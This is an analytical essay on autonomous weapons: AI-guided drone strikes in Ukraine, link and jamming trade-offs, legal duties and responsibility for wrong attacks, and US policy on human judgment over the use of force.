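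The missing antennas do not prove that the drone was autonomous. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without antennas could simply follow a programmed route. The contents of its unencrypted computer are stronger evidence. Investigators say they found stored images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. The San Juan Daily Star also reports that air-defence commanders first inferred autonomy from the hardware and that further investigation then confirmed it.

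The evidence has gaps. The investigators belong to one side of the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from other drones. Code can also show a drone's capabilities without showing what it did on a particular flight. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's account, she said this would be so if the findings were confirmed, which is a safer claim given these gaps.

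Even if the findings are right, the three people died when the drone crashed, not because software mistook them for propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Humans had sent it to a petrol station in a city. An operator with a video link might have steered around the wall, but might then have hit the propane tanks.

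The evidence for earlier cases is weaker. *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons* (Sheehan, 2025) relays reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2U drones a day and that seven of them attacked a civilian area. The V2U can navigate without satellite signals and identify targets. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) mentions attacks on people at markets, but the summary is AI-generated. Neither source establishes that the software, rather than the person who programmed the route, chose the people as targets. Sheehan describes similar uncertainty about the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020, where United Nations experts lacked the evidence to say that unsupervised drones had killed anyone.

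Ukraine has tested such weapons too. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a report that drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and treats it as unconfirmed. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has since told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. He also described recent tests in occupied Crimea against fuel storage and military equipment. His account is not independent proof of the Chasiv Yar report.

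Zhluktenko says the systems now on the battlefield still largely have a human in the loop. This is consistent with Fedorov's statement if the autonomous attacks were trials. Meduza likewise reports that so far both sides have used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets an operator has already chosen.

None of the three rules applies to a drone like the Molniya, because it has no link to lose. Nobody can recall it, and the same may be true of a Harpy. Removing the link protects a drone from jamming and from hackers who would use its radio. Scharre thought that fear of hacking would be a strange reason to choose full autonomy, since malware can still enter during maintenance and the operators would have given up their means of regaining control. But his argument does not address the advantage Zakharchenko describes, that a drone without a link is harder to detect.

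Defenders also can't use jamming to stop such drones. In Zaporizhzhia they have put up about 240 miles of netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheets may save a tank, but a drone that fails to recognize the tank will still come down somewhere with its explosive on board.

### Ways to keep or replace the link

#### Controllers nearby

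Scharre would send uncrewed vehicles ahead and put their controllers in crewed vehicles some distance behind. Moving a transmitter from 20 kilometres to 5 kilometres from a drone makes the signal reaching the drone 16 times stronger, so the enemy needs a stronger or closer jammer. The controller can then approve each attack, which reduces the legal risk, but she and her crew are in more danger than at a distant base.

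#### Low-bandwidth approval

A link that resists jamming usually carries less data. It may be too slow for live video but fast enough for a still picture and a one-word answer. At 10 kilobits a second, a 50-kilobyte picture takes 40 seconds to arrive. If the controller needs ten seconds to decide, she is relying on a picture at least 50 seconds old when she gives her approval. That delay hardly matters for a fixed radar, but a truck driving at 15 metres a second would have moved 750 metres.

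#### Fibre-optic cable

Both Russia and Ukraine also use drones that unwind a thin glass fibre behind them. Radio jammers cannot affect the fibre, which carries clear video until the end of the flight. Because the drone does not transmit by radio, it also avoids radio detectors. A fibre can therefore provide the main advantages of a drone that flies without a link while keeping an operator in control.

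However, the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits how far the drone can fly. A fibre would be no use to an aircraft patrolling for hours over a distant coast. Even with a better cable, each drone would still need its own pilot. UNIAN reports that Ukraine sees autonomy partly as a way for a smaller army to have one person control many systems.

#### Relays between drones

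In a mesh network, each drone passes on signals for the others, so a message can take another route if one drone is lost. Moroziuk (2026), in *Very difficult to defeat*, reports that Russia uses such networks in long-range attack drones, whose cameras show Kyiv's streets and apartment blocks as the drones approach. The network reduces the attacker's operational risk. Whether it also reduces legal risk depends on whether the operator uses the images to avoid apartment blocks or to hit them.

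#### Limits on area, duration and target type

Limits set before launch can replace part of what a link provides. The patrol drone could be programmed to attack only military radars within five kilometres of the headland, and to turn back after 20 minutes without contact. Sheehan notes that the US directive already requires autonomous weapons to be able to end an engagement whose objectives they cannot meet.

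Such limits would not help the drone recognise an ambulance beside the radar, and an area limit works only if the drone can determine its position. Jamming often affects satellite navigation as well as communication, so it can cut off the operator and make the area limit unreliable at the same time. Some Ukrainian drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. The Ukrainian expert quoted by UNN still warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

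An air-defence gun that loses contact for a minute can stop firing and wait. A cheap attack drone has too little fuel to wait, so its designers have to decide whether it should land, destroy itself somewhere safe or continue the attack. The choice is easiest where the drone can stay over water or empty ground, and hardest over a city, where landing or self-destructing can also kill someone.

### How quickly an approval goes out of date

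The law has its own tests for attacks ordered in advance. The factual question is whether what the commander knew when he approved the target is still true when the missile arrives. The target may have moved, civilians may have come close, or the war may have changed.

How fast this happens depends on the target. Suppose mobile launchers stay in one place for an hour on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that a launcher has left within t minutes of the last sighting is then 1 − e^(−t/60). Suppose also that a civilian vehicle stops at the same spot every 20 minutes on average and stays for about five minutes. None was there at the last sighting.

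| Time since the last look | Launcher has left | A civilian vehicle is at the spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 1 minute | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| 10 minutes | 15% | 19% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 22% |
| 3 hours | 95% | 22% |

These invented numbers illustrate why a lock in the last ten seconds is so different from an order given before take-off. In the first row, the approval is almost as good as a fresh one. After an hour, the launcher has probably gone. The last column rises quickly and then levels off, because after about ten minutes the last look is hardly a better guide to civilians than general knowledge of the traffic.

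A radar fixed to a headland will still be there three hours after an operator approves a strike, but the people around it can change in that time. Advance approval works best for fixed targets in places where civilians seldom go, such as a radar on a fenced military island. A radar beside a busy road still needs a recent check for civilians.

A commander can give each approval an expiry time, which the drone can apply without a link. If he accepts a 10 percent chance that the launcher has left, approval to strike it should expire after about six minutes. If he accepts the same chance that a civilian vehicle has arrived, approval should expire in less than three. The time should run from when someone last checked the target, not from when he signed the order, because the information may already be old when he signs, as at Minab, where it was years old when the missiles hit.

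The drone can make some checks itself just before it fires. It could hold its missile if its camera no longer shows a radar, or if it detects a vehicle nearby. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst quoted by UNN, explains that such software compares the camera's picture with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator would. It may detect a car but be unable to tell whether the people in it are soldiers.

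A drone's camera cannot show it that the two sides have agreed to a ceasefire, or that a friendly unit is due to reach the headland in ten minutes. A short recall signal could get through when video cannot, but strong enough jamming would block that too. If a ceasefire is scheduled for noon, the commander can set every approval to expire before then. But if a ceasefire begins without warning, a drone already out of contact will keep following its old orders until they expire or it runs out of fuel.

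## What the law requires of people, and who answers for a wrong attack

A drone attack that was lawful when ordered can become unlawful if the situation changes after take-off. The drone has no legal duties, so any breach of the law is a breach by the people who planned, ordered or carried out the attack.

### Three legal duties

The main rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it, but the core rules also bind states as customary law.

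*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that moment. A bridge may qualify while enemy tanks are crossing it but no longer qualify once the front has moved.

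*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Because both are forecasts, an attack can be unlawful even if it happens to kill no civilians. If the commander had no reason to expect anyone there, an attack that kills a family can still be lawful. The law gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) notes that each commander has to make this judgment individually, although an international tribunal has measured such judgments against those of a "reasonable military commander".

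The rules on *precautions in attack* require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target. Attackers must also choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a planner who has a month to prepare must check more thoroughly than a crew that has to decide within a minute.

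### One radar near houses

Suppose an enemy air-defence radar stands 60 metres from a row of occupied houses, and destroying it would open a route for an air attack that night. A large bomb would probably kill people in the nearest houses, while a small missile would probably break only their windows. If both are equally likely to destroy the radar, the duty to take precautions rules out the bomb. The table shows which judgements remain under three ways of using a drone armed with the small missile.

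| | Operator approves the strike | Operator supervises and has 20 seconds to cancel | Drone searches an area for any enemy radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distinction** | She checks that the object is the radar. | Software identifies the radar, and she may notice a mistake. | Software relies on the radar's signal. |
| **Proportionality** | She or her commander can judge it again just before the strike. | The commander judges it before launch, for this site. | The commander judges it before launch, for every site the drone might find. |
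| **Precautions** | She can refuse, or wait until people leave. | She can cancel if she notices people nearby. | The commander can exclude places and set a time limit. |

Requiring the operator to approve each attack protects the houses best if she can see them. If her screen shows only a radar symbol on a map, she has no more information about the people inside than the software has. When she only supervises the system, her duty to cancel an attack depends on what becomes apparent to her, and very little will become apparent if she is watching a dozen drones. A commander who relies on her to notice civilians has to keep her workload light enough for her to do so.

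The area search creates a harder problem. Suppose the area contains ten enemy radars, two of them near houses, and the drone is equally likely to find any of the ten. A strike on either radar near the houses would kill three civilians on average, and a strike on any other would kill none. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.6, which the commander might consider acceptable for destroying a radar. But he might consider three deaths excessive if he had to decide on a strike near the houses separately.

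Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, and the answer partly determines which calculation the law requires. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, hold that it begins when someone activates the weapon, because everything in the area that matches its target profile is then in danger. On this view the commander must assess the whole search before launch. Others think an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target, but by then there may be nobody able to assess it. The commander can avoid the difficulty by excluding the two sites near houses, which means giving up two of the ten radars. The duty to take precautions probably requires him to exclude them if he knows where they are.

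The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for UN talks, defends weapons of this kind. It points out that many states already use weapons that detect enemy radar signals, and that sensors can detect frequencies civilian objects generally do not emit. Such a signal is good evidence for distinguishing military from civilian objects, but it does not show whether civilians are nearby. The paper also compares an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fire on the same ground. That comparison works when the whole area is a military objective, but not on a residential street.

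### Human control or lawful results

In a report for SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Boulanin and his colleagues describe two schools of thought among the experts they consulted. One holds that the obstacles to lawful autonomous attacks are technical, so people could leave more of an attack to software if it became good enough at recognising civilians and adapting to changed circumstances. The other holds that the law already limits autonomy because its rules call for value judgments by people who know the context, a duty that better software would not remove.

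The United States accepts that people must make the legal judgments but denies that this requires any particular form of control. Its working paper says that the machine need not assess whether a target is lawful, since a commander can use it only where his own assessment will hold. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, American diplomats at UN talks in 2025 said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law. Russia and Israel also opposed the term. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, had recommended that the talks focus on outcomes rather than processes such as human control.

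The treaty supports the second school up to a point. It places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that duty would mean little if no person judged the attack. But the treaty does not require a person to approve each strike, or limit how long before impact the judgment may be made. The crew launching a cruise missile may make that judgment an hour before it hits. The most defensible reading is that people must judge each attack close enough to impact that the facts they relied on are still true.

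Good results cannot replace a judgment about proportionality, which depends on what the attacker expected. A weapon's record still matters as evidence of what he should have expected. If a type of drone had hit houses in one of every 20 earlier attacks, a commander who sent it into a town could hardly claim that he had not expected it might do so again. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016) treats situational awareness as a necessary condition for lawful autonomy, whether a person, a machine or a combination of the two is acting. A good average record does not show that anyone had this awareness in a particular attack.

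The dispute matters less for present weapons than it seems to. Boulanin and colleagues report that both schools expect limits on the weapon and on where it operates, as well as some human interaction with it. The researchers themselves think human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

### The objection to delegated killing

Some people would object to a machine deciding to kill even if it obeyed every rule. That objection is separate from the dispute over whether machines would make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Arkin is hopeful that they would. The US working paper also judges by results, arguing that using a technology that protects civilians better is likely to be more ethical than not using it.

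Critics of delegated killing object to how the decision is made. They argue that a person who takes a life must have reasons for it, be able to state them, and answer to others who contest them. A machine that matches sensor data to a stored profile does none of this. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that people targeted by machines "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". A soldier can also spare an enemy whom the law allows him to kill. Programmers could make a weapon hold fire when it detects a white flag, but it would not show mercy in a situation they had not anticipated.

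One reply to this objection is that artillery crews also kill people they never see, and it is hard to say how killing a conscript with a shell recognises their humanity more than killing them with an autonomous drone does. Defenders of the objection can answer that the artillery crew chose the place and time of the attack. That difference is real, but it is small when the crew is firing at coordinates someone else supplied.

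The objection applies most strongly to weapons that target individual people and least to guns that shoot down missiles. An attack on the radar falls between these cases because soldiers may be working inside it. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a strict version of the objection would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons except those used against uninhabited military targets such as missiles and drones.

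Critics also use the Martens Clause, a treaty provision dating from 1899, to connect the objection to the law. Where no specific rule applies, the clause leaves people under the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". The ICRC takes this to mean that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty prohibits it. But the clause provides no way to determine what the public conscience requires, so it cannot settle the argument by itself.

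### What makes control meaningful

Adding a person to the process does not answer the ethical objection if that person doesn't deliberate. Human Rights Watch (2018) explained that some states add "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to "human control" to stress that control should not be illusory. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), a group led by US Army researchers, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to two premises: using force without any human control is unacceptable, and so is having a person press a button at a computer's prompting without understanding the situation.

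The US government rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" but agrees that having a person press a button to approve an attack does not ensure human judgment. Its working paper describes an operator who has meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but exercises "little, if any, judgment" because she is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve its recommendations. The American directive therefore requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that American officials think "control" could imply that weapons must depend on constant human input. The US wording also allows for automation that improves judgment, for example by taking over routine tasks so that the operator has time to study the target area.

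Boulanin and colleagues give the most usable account of meaningful control, which they mostly call "human control". The people using a weapon must be reasonably certain of its effects where they use it, and they must exercise judgment and intent in the specific attack. In the radar example, the commander could limit the drone to one radar frequency and a small warhead, attack when the nearest houses are empty, and give the operator a live picture and a way to cancel the attack. If one of these measures is weak, the others matter more. For instance, if the enemy is likely to jam the link, the drone needs tighter limits.

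This account can also conflict with the US classification of weapons. Boulanin and colleagues write that if a person rubber-stamps a machine's choice of target, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. The Pentagon would still call it semi-autonomous if the operator formally selected each target.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, note that people have more time to think before an attack but know more about the situation during it. They propose that people make as many of the moral decisions as possible in advance and adjust them at the last minute. A guided torpedo clearly carries out a decision its crew has already made. A vessel that attacks whatever its software classifies as a threat has much more room to interpret its orders, but the researchers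 see no sharp boundary between the two.

Meaningful control can require many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who add one safety officer to the number of vehicles and the number of payloads on them:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

One drone with one payload would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21, whereas some armed forces want one person to run all ten. A larger crew should catch more mistakes, but it also makes it harder to tell who was at fault for a wrong attack.

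### From the operator to the state

Suppose the missile meant for the radar hits the nearest house and kills four people. Investigators could look for fault in several places.

The *operator* is the last person who could have stopped the missile. To convict her of a war crime, however, prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, though recklessness is enough in some courts. If she honestly believed she was approving a strike on the radar, she probably committed no crime, but her service may still discipline her. Madison and colleagues call the Kunduz hospital attack, which killed 42 people, a severe breach of humanitarian law. US Central Command nevertheless concluded that it was not a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

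The *commander* answers for his own decisions, including a decision to use a weapon that he had reason to think unsuitable near houses. He may also bear command responsibility, a doctrine that makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a machine cannot commit a crime. If the operator has not committed one either, prosecutors would have to show that the commander himself was at fault in launching the weapon or in setting its limits.

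The *developer* may have written the faulty software years earlier without knowing where anyone would use it. Victims also struggle to sue arms makers. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed a suit that relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 had brought against the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. The court reasoned in part that combatants owe no duty of care to those they attack in wartime, and it extended this protection to the manufacturers.

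The state is responsible for its armed forces' breaches of the law, and owes reparation for them, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Relatives of the four people would not have to prove which officer or engineer made the mistake, but they would still need a government willing to pay or a court able to compel it. Compensation also does not identify which person or office has to change its practice.

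### The responsibility gap

In a 2007 article, "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody who could justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He reasoned that the programmers may have warned that the machine's behaviour is unpredictable, that the commander did not choose the victim and could not foresee whom the machine would attack, and that punishing the machine makes no sense. Since Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to answer for each death, he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

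The best reply is that unpredictability counts against the commander. He can answer for the result if he could foresee roughly what the weapon would do, and otherwise he should not have launched the attack, because he had no basis for judging it proportionate. Boulanin and colleagues similarly hold that attackers can limit a weapon's effects, as the law requires, only if they can reasonably foresee those effects.

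This reply does not cover every case. Suppose the developer tested the weapon thoroughly and the commander used it within its limits, but it failed in a way nobody could reasonably have expected and killed four people. No individual did anything wrong. The same can happen when a part breaks in an ordinary missile, and most people would call that an accident. Such cases are harder to recognise with autonomous weapons, because it is harder to say what the users of a learning system should have expected.

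The number of people involved in an attack creates another gap in responsibility. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from going to war to carrying out the strike. Each person may reasonably rely on what others did earlier, so a serious wrong can result from many faults that are each too small to punish. The Minab school strike seems to fit this description, even though it used ordinary cruise missiles. A military can narrow this gap by deciding beforehand who must verify what.

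### Orders written in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a document for this purpose called an *advance control directive*. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would likewise decide beforehand what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene.

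The commander would first work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow the simulation down for engagements too fast for people to follow, and speed it up for long patrols on which little happens. The directive would then describe the system and the conditions it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and the risks he accepts. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the people who authorised the mission, and specify the records to keep for later review. For the radar search, it might permit attacks on radars using listed frequencies until 4 a.m., exclude a zone around the houses, and name the officer who had last checked the map.

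If a house was hit anyway, investigators could establish whether the developer had misdescribed the weapon, the commander had accepted too much risk, or someone had launched it outside its limits. Devitt adds that a commander can be morally responsible only if he decides freely, knows the relevant facts and can act on them. A commander who signed off with only partial information would not meet these conditions.

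The medical model also gives reasons for caution. Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives often have little effect on important outcomes, because patients' conditions change quickly and in unplanned ways. Conditions in war can change at least as fast. More fundamentally, a patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas the people in the houses have not agreed to any risk. The directive can record why the commander thought the risk to them was lawful, but it cannot make an excessive risk acceptable. And a commander who signs 80 pages in ten minutes is still approving attacks reflexively, even though he does so in advance.

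### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries more that the wrong person will take the blame than that nobody will. Elish (2019) examined well-known accidents, including Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, and their press coverage in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She found that people may attribute an accident to someone who had only limited control over the automated system. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for applied ethnographers, the "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

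The law can encourage this. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes that software controls a modern airliner for most of a flight, yet US regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn of the same result when designers give a person a decision without enough time or information to make it. Devitt calls a soldier in this position a "cooked apple", as opposed to a "bad apple" who knowingly does wrong. The soldier's role in the system has taken away his awareness and ability to act, and Devitt does not consider him responsible for the result.

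The danger Elish describes does not always occur. An Army board came close to what she describes when it recommended a reprimand for a Patriot officer after the Army had trained its crews to trust the system. But the Navy ultimately punished nobody after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. Operators can also deserve blame. If an operator approves the strike without looking at a recent picture that shows children playing beside the radar, the failure is partly hers.

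Blaming the wrong person is unfair and puts other people at risk. If the inquiry into the Tornado had considered only the crew who fired, the Patriot's overly broad missile criteria and missing identification codes could have led another crew to make the same mistake. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without affecting decisions. Such an operator can still be blamed, which leaves her superiors with less reason to correct the system.

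### When approval prevents unlawful harm

Suppose software proposes 200 strikes on radars, and ten of them would be unlawful because too many civilians are nearby. One operator sees a recent picture of each site and has two minutes to study it. She refuses seven of the ten unlawful strikes, along with five lawful ones. A second operator sees only a symbol on a map, has five seconds for each decision and refuses nothing. Both are humans in the loop, and the records would show that each approved every strike that went ahead, but the first operator prevented seven unlawful strikes and the second approved all ten.

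The first operator can make this difference because she can see whether civilians are present. A better view of the radar alone would not have helped her. Her refusal also has to stop the missile rather than send the proposal to someone less careful.

Even a well-equipped operator cannot correct an unlawful policy, such as a commander's rule that destroying any radar, however unimportant, justifies ten civilian deaths. Her presence may make matters worse if the commander relies on her to catch mistakes and so puts less effort into checking maps or excluding sites near houses.

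A military could distinguish between the two operators by recording what each saw, how long she had and what happened when she refused to approve a strike. Those records would also help establish who was responsible for a wrong attack. The first operator may have to explain why she approved the three strikes she failed to recognize as unlawful. An inquiry into the second operator's attacks should begin with whoever gave her only five seconds and a map symbol, because that person could have prevented the attacks, while she had almost no chance to.

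## How governments regulate human control of weapons

The people who bought the software, wrote the procedures and set the pace of attack have already limited what an operator with five seconds and a map symbol can do. Government policy can influence those earlier decisions. The United States has published an unusually detailed policy on autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 the parties to a UN weapons convention agreed to start drafting international rules.

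### What the American directive requires

The central rule of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require every weapon to have a human "in the loop", a phrase it never uses, and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further input from an operator. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where and when to switch such a weapon on and what it may attack.

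The decision to turn on the automatic mode of a ship's gun facing missiles may satisfy the directive's requirement for human judgment. The same requirement might mean that someone has to look at a recent picture before a strike near houses. The directive leaves this open, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision for keeping an ambiguity from the 2012 text. Requiring a person to approve every shot would have ruled out automatic defences that ships may need, but the loose wording makes it hard to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

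Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. This limits how long a failure can last and how many wrong targets the weapon can reach. After the first operational tests, any software change requires further testing to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features.

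The interface must show trained operators which actions they have to take and which the weapon will take by itself, display the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Patriot crew that brought its battery to "ready" without realising it would fire needed this kind of display. The armed services must also train operators to understand what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, which could reduce the uncritical trust that Patriot crews learned.

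These rules would have been less help to the crew that shot down the Tornado. The directive calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit, but it does not require an operator to have evidence independent of the computer's label. It also sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per supervisor. Commanders and the people who write procedures have to decide these matters.

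The directive also sets no acceptable error rate. It aims to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and says this does not mean avoiding risk by never attacking. That is sensible for a missile defence, which has to fire to protect anyone. But officials could disagree about whether a weapon that makes one wrong attack in every 10,000 encounters meets the standard.

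### Senior approval and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons outside a few exempt groups need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check the legal review, the test results or plans, and whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

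Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that attack only objects and defend bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks. Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles from objects that attack them are also exempt, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. All of these must still meet the testing and interface rules.

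A new gun like Phalanx would therefore be exempt from senior review, even in its automatic mode. A drone that searches an area for any enemy radar would need both approvals, and so would a supervised gun that fires at people, even if it only guarded a base. The exemption follows the limits that made older supervised weapons tolerable, but it also covers systems like the Patriot. An aircraft presumably counts as an object even with a crew aboard, so a new air-defence system that never had a senior review could shoot down friendly pilots.

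Officials must review a weapon again if a change to its software, mission, targets or surroundings takes it outside what they approved. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon in a way that would need approval, so the crew of a counter-drone gun could not decide on their own to let it fire automatically at infantry. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the basic rule about human judgment still applies. Congress has since passed a provision on the notification of such waivers, listed in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

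People outside the government usually can't tell whether a particular weapon passed the review, received a waiver or was exempt. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular system.

The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or software that is not part of a weapon system. A targeting tool such as Maven probably falls into the last group, so the directive would not have required anyone to test whether Maven flagged the outdated entry for the school in Minab. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive also does not bind other parts of the US government, including the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and law enforcement and border control. Exports go through existing arms-sales procedures, and Human Rights Watch warned that the United States would lose exclusive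 control over any weapons it transferred.

A GAO review gives some evidence of how closely developers follow the Pentagon's related AI guidelines. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed officials working on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including target-recognition systems. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches these guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, monitoring matters a great deal for software that may fail when conditions change, and the directive requires it for weapons that go through senior review.

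### The American changes of 2026

#### The targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the US military approved new doctrine on how to choose targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg saw the text, and its report, carried by NDTV, quotes a new chapter on the future that describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, fast wars and the enemy's own AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon. But it presents human approval as a practice the military may eventually abandon, whereas under the directive the right level of judgment depends on the weapon.

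The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. In the meantime, commanders remain responsible for what their forces attack and when, and for whether those forces obey the law of war. One passage suggests that AI could confirm a target by comparing data from several sources. This would help only if the sources were independent of one another, as is also true of human reviewers.

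The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions also said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, another official went further and said the directive itself maintains that an operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not say that. The first official's account may still describe current practice with AI, because the Pentagon may not count older automatic defences, which run on fixed rules, as AI. However, the department could change that practice without amending the directive.

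#### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave the defense secretary until 3 September to update the directive. According to CSIS, the accompanying order for yearly reviews puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for new AI systems to respect the chain of command and to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. A weapon under human supervision could meet that definition without anyone approving its shots. The memorandum neither repeats the phrase about appropriate human judgment nor requires the Pentagon to drop it, so the defense secretary has considerable freedom in rewriting the policy.

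The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have finished one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new one is public, the 2023 version remains the best available guide to American policy.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hasty rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to use their judgment. Shorter testing would make rare failures harder to find. Yearly reviews could correct bad rules sooner, though developers may struggle to finish a long test programme if the requirements change every year.

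#### Faster approval and a new command

Other orders have come out before the rewrite. In a memorandum signed on 28 September, Hegseth told the armed forces to approve defences against drones faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Commanders are to weigh the danger of delay as well as that of using the weapon. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

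The order responds to a real operational risk, since a cheap drone could kill people at a base without a working defence. Sharing reviews also saves time, but if the first service misses a flaw, the others will inherit it. The Pentagon said the memorandum did not change the rules for operating these weapons, so commanders still have to decide when a gun may fire without approval.

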